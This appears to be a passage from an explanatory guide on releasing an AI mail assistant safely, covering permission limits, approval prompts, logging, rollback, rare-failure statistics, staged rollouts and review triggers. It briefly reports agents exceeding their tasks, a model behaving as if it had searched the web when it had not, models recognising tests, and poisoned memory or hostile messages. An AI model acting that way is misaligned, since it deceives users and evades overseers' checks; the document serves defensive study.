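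Microsoft recommends setting "never do" boundaries. The mail assistant's maker could forbid it to delete mail permanently, change forwarding rules or write to more than 50 people at once. The mail server and the sending tool should enforce these rules, because a model may fail to follow an instruction. Without a daily limit as well, the assistant could reach 3,000 people in 60 batches. These limits would also prevent an office manager from using the assistant to tell 3,000 employees that the building is closed. The team still has to anticipate the dangerous actions, though not their causes.

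Least privilege means giving each part of a product only the access it needs. Copilot Cowork has no more access than its user, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). This protects other people's files, but an agent working for a finance director could still open almost everything. The mail assistant could instead get access to one folder for one task. It would then miss a contract that someone had filed in the wrong place, or have to interrupt the user to ask for more access. Tight permissions also don't stop an agent from doing more than the user wanted. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had seen agents exceed their task while staying within their permissions.

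The same paper suggests that approval prompts show whether an action can be undone, and that irreversible actions require stronger confirmation. The mail assistant could archive messages freely but ask before sending one. Holding each reply for 30 seconds would also let users take back some mistakes, though it would delay every reply.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a user study in which participants approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt, 33% when they saw a log of the agent's steps, and 24% when the prompt explained the consequences. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, so most of the benefit probably came from having the facts at all. Approval of legitimate requests fell from 92% to 86%. With a similar fall, the mail assistant's users would reject nearly 600,000 more good replies a day.

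Asking users for permission more often can make matters worse, because some turn on automatic approval to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that automatic approval played a part in 80. Letting users write their own permission rules may not help. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), agents working under such rules carried out 148 unwanted actions, 133 of which users had approved when asked.

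The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends independent layers of protection, so that others can still prevent harm if one fails. If users approve 24% of unsafe replies and a restriction on new recipients lets through 10% of them, 2.4% get past both, provided the two fail independently. But they may fail together, because a hostile message from a colleague's stolen account could satisfy the restriction and also look harmless to the user.

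Logging helps the maker find the cause of a failure and the people affected, though it doesn't prevent the failure. The mail assistant's log should record what text went into each prompt, where it came from, what the assistant did and who approved it. The assistant must not be able to change the log. When Copilot's main audit log had a gap, Microsoft could still investigate because a second logging system had recorded the activity. A full log would create a privacy risk, because it would contain a second copy of millions of people's mail. Deleting entries after a week would reduce that risk but would destroy the evidence of a false address that a stranger planted three weeks earlier.

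Finally, the maker needs a way to withdraw a release, and has to practise using it. A separate switch for each feature would let the maker stop the assistant from sending mail while it continues to write summaries. OpenAI took about a day to roll back its GPT-4o update. If the mail assistant failed 60,000 times a day, a withdrawal that took a day would allow 60,000 more failures, while one that took ten minutes would allow about 400. The drawbacks are that the maker has to keep an older version ready, and that users may lose a feature they depend on because of a false alarm.

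### How little a clean test proves

If a product fails with probability *p* on each request, the chance that it passes all of *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A team that sees no failures in *n* tests can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons of this rule when their peers were reporting operations with no complications. It recommended the rule for samples of more than 30.

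If the mail assistant passes all 10,000 tests, its failure rate could still be 0.03%, which would mean 60,000 failures a day at 200 million daily requests. Ruling out a one-in-a-million failure rate would take about three million tests with no failures, and a rate just under that limit would still mean nearly 200 failures a day.

The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes about drug trials. If only 300 of the 10,000 tests were in Portuguese, the failure rate in Portuguese could be as high as 1%. Repetition can also mislead, because running each of 100 messages 100 times teaches a team a lot about those messages but still gives it only 100 samples of what people write.

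All of this assumes that the tests resemble real use. That assumption fails when an attacker searches for the rare message that works and then sends it to everyone, or when people use the product in ways the team had no reason to test. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked a model to sort transcripts into tests and ordinary use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each type of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

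To make tests more realistic, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took the beginnings of past ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and had a new model write the next reply. For types of misbehaviour whose rate later changed by at least half, this method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

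Replaying conversations can also reveal unexpected failures. It would have exposed GPT-5.1's habit of using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. But the researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, and the true figure was 35.2. They also warn that a replay of one million conversations is unlikely to show a failure that happens once in 10 million. The method is little help with a new tool, and the mail assistant's maker couldn't use it before the first release because there would be no past requests to replay.

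Another way to learn more from a small test is to run each request many times and estimate the probability that it causes a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) converts each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). The highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests, so a team can fit the line to a small test and extend it. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the highest failure probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The method assumes that the larger set contains the same kinds of request, and the simulated attackers did not adapt.

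### Releasing in stages

Software companies often release a new version to a small share of users first. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a faulty version that fails 20% of requests. If it handles only 5% of the traffic, the overall failure rate is 1%, and engineers can compare the new version with the old one before the fault affects anyone else.

The maker can choose the size of the first stage by deciding how many failures it could tolerate before it noticed them and withdrew the product:

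users = tolerable failures ÷ (highest plausible failure rate × requests per user per day × days)

Suppose the mail assistant's maker would tolerate 100 ordinary failures in a week. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the highest plausible failure rate is 0.03%, so the first stage can have about 2,400 users. If those users make 336,000 requests without a failure, the 3/*n* rule lowers the highest plausible rate to about 0.0009%, and the second stage can have 80,000 users. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) automates a similar calculation, choosing the largest next stage that keeps the risk of a bad result below a set limit.

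| Stage | Users | Rarest failure with a 95% chance of happening within a week | What the stage might reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,400 | 1 in 112,000 requests | Broken features and common mistakes |
| Second | 80,000 | 1 in 3.7 million | Problems in one language or type of firm |
| Third | 2.7 million | 1 in 126 million | Rare mix-ups and the first serious attacks |
| Everyone | 10 million | 1 in 467 million | Problems that arise when assistants write to one another |

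The first stage of a release reveals a failure only if someone notices it. If people notice only one misdirected reply in a hundred, a first stage with no reported failures is weaker evidence than the maker's 10,000 tests, and the maker has no good reason to expand the release. The maker could check a random sample of replies itself, with users' permission.

A rollout stage with few users is also poor at measuring slight effects. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes how LinkedIn starts with a small group to limit risk, then moves to half of its users, which gives the most precise comparison. LinkedIn may add a stage to check that its computers can handle the load, and it sometimes keeps about 5% of users on the old version for more than a month to see whether an effect lasts. *SQR* recommends at least a week at the halfway stage, because a one-day trial gives too much weight to heavy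 users.

Even a month may be too short for some harms to appear. Users might gradually stop reading their mail carefully, or a poisoned memory might have no effect until the next contract. Other harms may go unreported. A rejected job applicant won't know that a summary left out their main qualification, so they can't complain. Problems between assistants are also hard to see early, when few people have one. If 1% of people have the assistant and everyone writes to one another at random, only one message in 10,000 has an assistant at both ends.

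Microsoft released its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 in stages. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) announced a private preview on 2 June, which customers could request to join through a form. According to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026), the model was in public preview by 12 August, ten weeks later. Neither announcement gives the number of customers, the conditions for moving to the public stage or any problems found in the private preview. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, written for the private preview, has no information under "acceptable use policy" or "supported language".

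A preview like this is good for finding mistakes that come up in customers' ordinary work. It is less suited to finding misuse for cyberattacks, one of the three main risks Microsoft identified for the model, since few criminals would apply for access under their own company's name. Ten weeks without an attack would therefore be weak evidence about what happens when anyone can use the model.

### When to repeat the review

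A review describes the product and its users at one moment, so the maker should decide in advance which changes will reopen it:

| Change | Example from the mail assistant | What to review again |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The supplier replaces the model | All the tests, since the new model may fail where the old one passed |
| New tool | The assistant can open web links | Trust boundaries and the routes by which data can leave |
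| Memory | The assistant saves users' preferences | What it stores, for how long, and who can delete it |
| New user group | A school buys it for pupils | The stakeholder table and protections for children |
| Observed use | Recruiters ask it to rank applicants | Intended uses and the criteria for sensitive uses |

Software can detect most of the first three changes and hold the release until someone has done the review. Sales staff may be the first to know about a new user group. Discovering new uses requires examining how people use the product, as Microsoft did when it analysed 37.5 million Copilot conversations, with identifying details removed, for one study. The mail assistant's maker could count types of request without storing the messages, and review any unsupported use that exceeds 0.1% of requests. But 0.1% is 200,000 requests a day, so dangerous uses such as ranking applicants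 should trigger a review at any level. The maker also needs a regular review to catch small changes that don't trigger one on their own.

Incidents are another reason to reopen a review. In 2025, Microsoft wrote incident response playbooks on 13 topics that gave its security, product and legal teams a common process, and staff rehearse them in exercises. Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions that year, and over 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. The company used what it learned to adjust its safeguards.

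Playbooks organised by topic, like any other list, can miss failures nobody foresaw, so the mail assistant's maker also needs a general one. Suppose the assistant answers an automatic out-of-office message, which triggers another automatic message, and the two exchange 9,000 messages overnight. The general playbook should list who can switch off sending, how to preserve the logs and who will contact the other company. Afterwards, the team should add loops between automatic senders to its threat model, write a test for them and give the risk an owner. The team should also ask what other software might answer the assistant. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes RAMPART, a tool that helps with the testing step by turning red teams' findings into repeatable tests.

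The list will still depend on who reports problems. Security researchers know how to contact a response centre, but the colleague whose salary letter leaked may not. The label on each AI-drafted reply could include a link for complaints, so people who don't use the assistant can report harm too.

### Users as test subjects

Critics can fairly say that a company which learns from failures after release is experimenting on people without their consent. Patients in a drug trial agree to take part after hearing about the risks, but someone in the mail assistant's first stage may not know there is a first stage, and the colleague in the salary letter never agreed to take part.

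Every release exposes people to unknown failures, because no affordable amount of testing can rule out rare ones. The maker can expose 2,400 people while it watches closely, or 10 million at once. If it never releases the assistant, nobody benefits. Drug testing has the same limit, so doctors continue to discover side effects after a drug goes on sale.

This reply justifies learning from failures that the maker could not reasonably have found earlier, but not skipping a test that would have taken a few days. It also gives the maker a reason to treat the first stage more like a trial, by telling participants about it, letting them leave and compensating anyone who is harmed. If the first stage were limited to internal mail at firms whose staff had agreed, most of the people affected would have had a choice.

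The maker should also decide beforehand what would make it stop the release. *Ethical oversight in impact evaluations* explains why such rules are difficult to write for field trials. They cover only the risks that someone anticipated, and applying them takes judgement, which is less credible when it comes from people with a stake in the result. The maker must also estimate how often the harm would happen anyway. People send letters to the wrong Maria without AI, so this would require a comparison group. An outside committee with the power to pause the release could address the conflict of interest and respond to harms that the rules don't cover.

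This approach doesn't work for harms so severe that the number of tolerable failures is zero, because the formula for the first stage then gives zero users. Jones and colleagues point out that for some high-stakes risks, a single failure can be catastrophic. A model that gives someone instructions for making a biological weapon, or an agent that disables a hospital's computers, does as much damage in a preview as in a full release. Companies also can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) recommends a period of controlled access before a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it.

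For such harms, the maker needs strong evidence of safety before anyone outside uses the product, or it should leave out the dangerous ability. In its threat modelling guidance, Microsoft likewise advises teams to rethink a feature that they can't defend without unacceptable harm. For example, a hospital might ask for a version of the mail assistant that can change patients' prescriptions. One wrong dose could kill someone, so a clean trial with 2,400 users would not be enough evidence, and the maker should refuse to add the feature. It could still offer summaries and drafts to the hospital's office staff.
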